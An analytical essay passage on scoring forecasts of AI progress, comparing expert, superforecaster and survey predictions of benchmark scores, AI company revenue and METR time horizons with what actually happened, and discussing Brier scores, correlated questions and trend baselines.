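The organizers of the olympiad forecasts asked for the year in which AI would win gold. If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen by July 2025, the superforecasters' probability of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score penalties are 3.8 and 2.5, respectively. The log score separates the two groups more because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%.

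If the three benchmark figures are the chances forecasters gave of models scoring at least as high as they actually did, the answer to every question is yes, because the threshold is the score models reached. A person who predicted 100% on every benchmark would then beat everyone. The figures do show that both groups' forecasts were too low, since a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, but they are weak evidence that the experts were more skillful.

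Another possible explanation for the experts' better AI forecasts is that they expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their climate forecasts worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups performed about equally well.

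Individual forecasters in both groups scored worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

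### The AI Digest survey of 2025

A larger group forecast AI's progress during 2025 for AI Digest. Epoch AI analyzed the answers from 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI. The survey's size questions were about the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of the year.

The last column of the table converts each size error into a date error. It assumes that scores rose in a straight line over the year and that revenue grew at a constant rate. Records actually rise in jumps, so the months are rough estimates.

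| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 | When the record passed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.7 months early |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.5 months early |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
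| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Not by the end of the year |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |

On all six measures, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change from the starting value. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7.1 points and the no-change forecast by 9.2.

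The best FrontierMath score, one of the starting values, rose from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts. According to Epoch AI, forecasts made before the announcement were around 30% too low, and those made afterward were around 10% too high. After Epoch AI published its analysis, a correction raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

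Forecasters could also give an 80% range. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, with an average of 81%. On revenue, only 58% did. The 81% average is weak evidence of good calibration because it depends on only five outcomes. The more than one hundred ranges for Cybench, for example, were all scored against the same result.

The survey also had yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so the question about it has no score.

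### One miss in dollars and in months

The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9, or 0.93 doublings, the worst miss in the survey when scored by size. Epoch AI called this the most striking result.

Scored as a date, it looks more ordinary. Revenue grew 4.75-fold over the year, which is 2.25 doublings. At a steady rate it passed $16 billion after

12 × log₂(16/6.4) / log₂(30.4/6.4) ≈ 7.1 months,

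or in early August, about five months early. The Cybench forecast was also about five months early, although being 20 points off on a benchmark sounds much milder than being off by a factor of two. Mullins's rule for long-range forecasts allowed an event to miss its date by 30% of the forecast period. By that standard the revenue and Cybench forecasts both fail, at 41% and 43%, while the OSWorld forecast passes at 26%.

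The same miss is a different number of months if the question uses a higher threshold. The forecast implies that revenue would multiply by 2.5 each year from its true starting value, which would take it to the actual figure of $30.4 billion in September 2026. For a question about when revenue would pass $30.4 billion, the forecast was therefore eight months late, not five. Both numbers are correct, because the five months measure how early revenue reached the forecast size, and the eight months measure how much longer it would have taken to reach the actual size at the forecast growth rate.

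A scorer who wants to help forecasters improve should look at the starting value. The survey's page listed revenue of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the listed value. If forecasters multiplied the listed value by the growth they expected, about half of the miss (0.45 doublings) came from the old figure and the rest (0.48 doublings) from underestimating growth.

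The forecasters' written reasons give this some support. Many said they had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year. Some may have mistaken annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, for the year's total, but only two of the 33 reasons clearly show this mistake.

### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. She also forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes.

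Within weeks, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a second post, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The first forecast now looks better than the second. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Compared with 27 hours, the January median was 0.17 doublings too low and the later guess of 100 hours was 1.9 doublings too high. The comparison isn't exact, because the year has a few weeks left and Cotra's higher guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. But one noisy measurement, with an interval spanning a factor of twelve, was weak evidence for raising the median by two doublings. The forecasters who raised their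 FrontierMath answers after o3 made a similar but smaller mistake.

Cotra had also made yes-or-no forecasts about whether AI would do ten tasks by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance on each of five tasks and about a 20% chance on each of the other five. In August she graded the forecasts with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had arguably done two more, making a simple visual novel and writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, which she thought it had achieved "in spirit". It hadn't organized a wedding, and she hadn't seen it plan a child's birthday party.

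Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached by mid-August doesn't show this on its own. She found two to four successes. Her probabilities implied about 3.8 by then if the chance of each task was the same every month. If the chance rises through the year as AI improves, they implied fewer, and two to four could be ahead of schedule. Her forecasts gave only the chance by December, which isn't enough to tell which case applies. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

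### How many independent tests there were

Together, these sets contain a few hundred questions, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because a single cause can move many of the answers. When AI companies learned to train models to reason at length, scores rose on mathematics, coding and hacking benchmarks at the same time. Epoch AI says scores on the survey's benchmarks are quite correlated.

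If the errors on any two questions have a correlation ρ, the average over n questions is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the 64 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are worth 4.7 independent ones, and no number of extra questions could bring the total above 5. With a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are worth 1.7. These correlations are guesses, and the real ones probably differ between topics.

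Correlated outcomes also make it harder to tell whether a score reflects luck. Metaculus simulated how a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored on its 64 questions, and the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treated the questions as independent. If their outcomes were correlated, scores would vary more by luck, and 0.207 would be even weaker evidence for or against calibration.

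The comparison between experts and superforecasters on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depends heavily on whether the outcomes were independent. With each outcome treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts gave the olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the three benchmarks were between 2.2 and 3.5. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios multiply, and the evidence favors the experts' view by 65 to 1. If one cause produced all four, they count as about one question, and the evidence favors the experts' view by less than 3 to 1.

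The best remedy is to spread questions over quantities that can change independently. Prieto's tournament did this to some extent, with questions on benchmarks, computing power, paper counts and economic figures, and the errors went in different directions. Covering more years also helps, because rapid progress in 2025 is weak evidence about the pace in 2028.

### Comparing forecasters fairly

Average scores can't be used to compare people who answered different questions, since one may have had easier questions. Metaculus notes that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score above 0.207 on any question with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. The 2016 experts' average of 0.19 on their tasks, compared with 0.207 on Metaculus, therefore doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

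The forecasters also need to have answered at about the same time. In the 2025 survey, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked 41st of 413 overall and his colleague Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th, but Kokotajlo had answered before o3 and Vollmer afterward. Among people with the same information, Kokotajlo ranked 8th of 138 and Vollmer ranked 8th of 275. Vollmer still did better, but by much less than the overall ranking suggests.

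Even when everyone answers the same questions, a contest can detect large differences in skill but miss small ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, and a gap at least that large would appear by luck more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

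Every comparison should include a trend baseline, because a group can beat other groups and still do worse than a simple extension of the trend. For Cotra's forecast, the obvious baseline is METR's own trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's new suite. Extending that from mid-January at the trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives 27.5 hours on 20 November, when METR reported 27. The trend since 2019 gives 16. The close match is partly luck, since METR had changed the tasks again by then, but a forecaster who only extended the recent trend would have done at least as well as one of the best in the survey. For revenue, Cotra had heard that it was growing three- to fourfold a year. Starting from the correct $6.4 billion, that gives $19 billion to $26 billion, which is closer to the actual figure than the median forecast of $16 billion.

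The scorer has to fix the trend and its starting value in advance. In the 2022 tournament, the institute used two fixed algorithms for every question. None of the AI-specific contests published a comparison with a trend, so their results can't show how much the forecasters improved on one.

### Fast years favor people who expect speed

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecasts from March 2025. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

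This ranking matches the order of the groups' optimism about AI. When progress is unexpectedly fast, the more optimistic group scores better whether or not its members know more about the subject. A stronger test of skill is whether the same people also correctly predict where progress will be slow, and the records are weaker there. AI Futures Project says its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

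In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. A good score over one to three years is therefore weak evidence of whose view of the 2030s is right.

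### Which form exposed which error

The size questions showed how large the errors were and in which direction. Prieto needed them to see that forecasters were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power, and without these questions nobody would have known that the revenue forecast was half the true figure. But their results could depend on the exact date, as the MATH result on closing day shows.

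Date questions were better at predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved. In 2016, experts underestimated the speed of progress in text and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics. The weakness was that 22 of the 32 tasks were still pending in 2023.

Yes-or-no questions recorded whether a prediction missed its deadline, but not by how much. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 graded predictions, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and they describe the misses as "timing, more than direction". For example, they predicted in 2018 that chip firms in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. A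 date question would have recorded an error of about three years, but on a yes-or-no question the prediction scored the same as one that never came true.

The writers graded their own forecasts. They gave no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate can't be turned into a Brier score. They were still right to set a strict deadline, because without it they could have counted the chip prediction as correct.

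AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* on the speed of its whole forecast path. The Hypermind forecasts for each June from 2022 to 2025 also formed a path on each benchmark, but Steinhardt graded each year separately.

### Whether any form picks out better forecasters

No record shows which form of question better identifies skilled forecasters. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same milestones in both forms, rank them on each, and check which ranking better predicted who did well the next time. The contests either asked each question in only one form or changed the questions along with the form. Metaculus used both forms, but its 64 yes-or-no questions covered different things from its 88 others, and it scored the crowd's forecasts, not individuals'.

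In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to give either years or probabilities for the same tasks. The results can show which form gets more accurate answers from similar people, but not which form better identifies the most accurate individuals, because nobody answered in both. The monthly LEAP panel could eventually show this, because its members answer many kinds of question over several years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the researchers look forward to finding out who was most accurate, but need more of the questions to resolve first.
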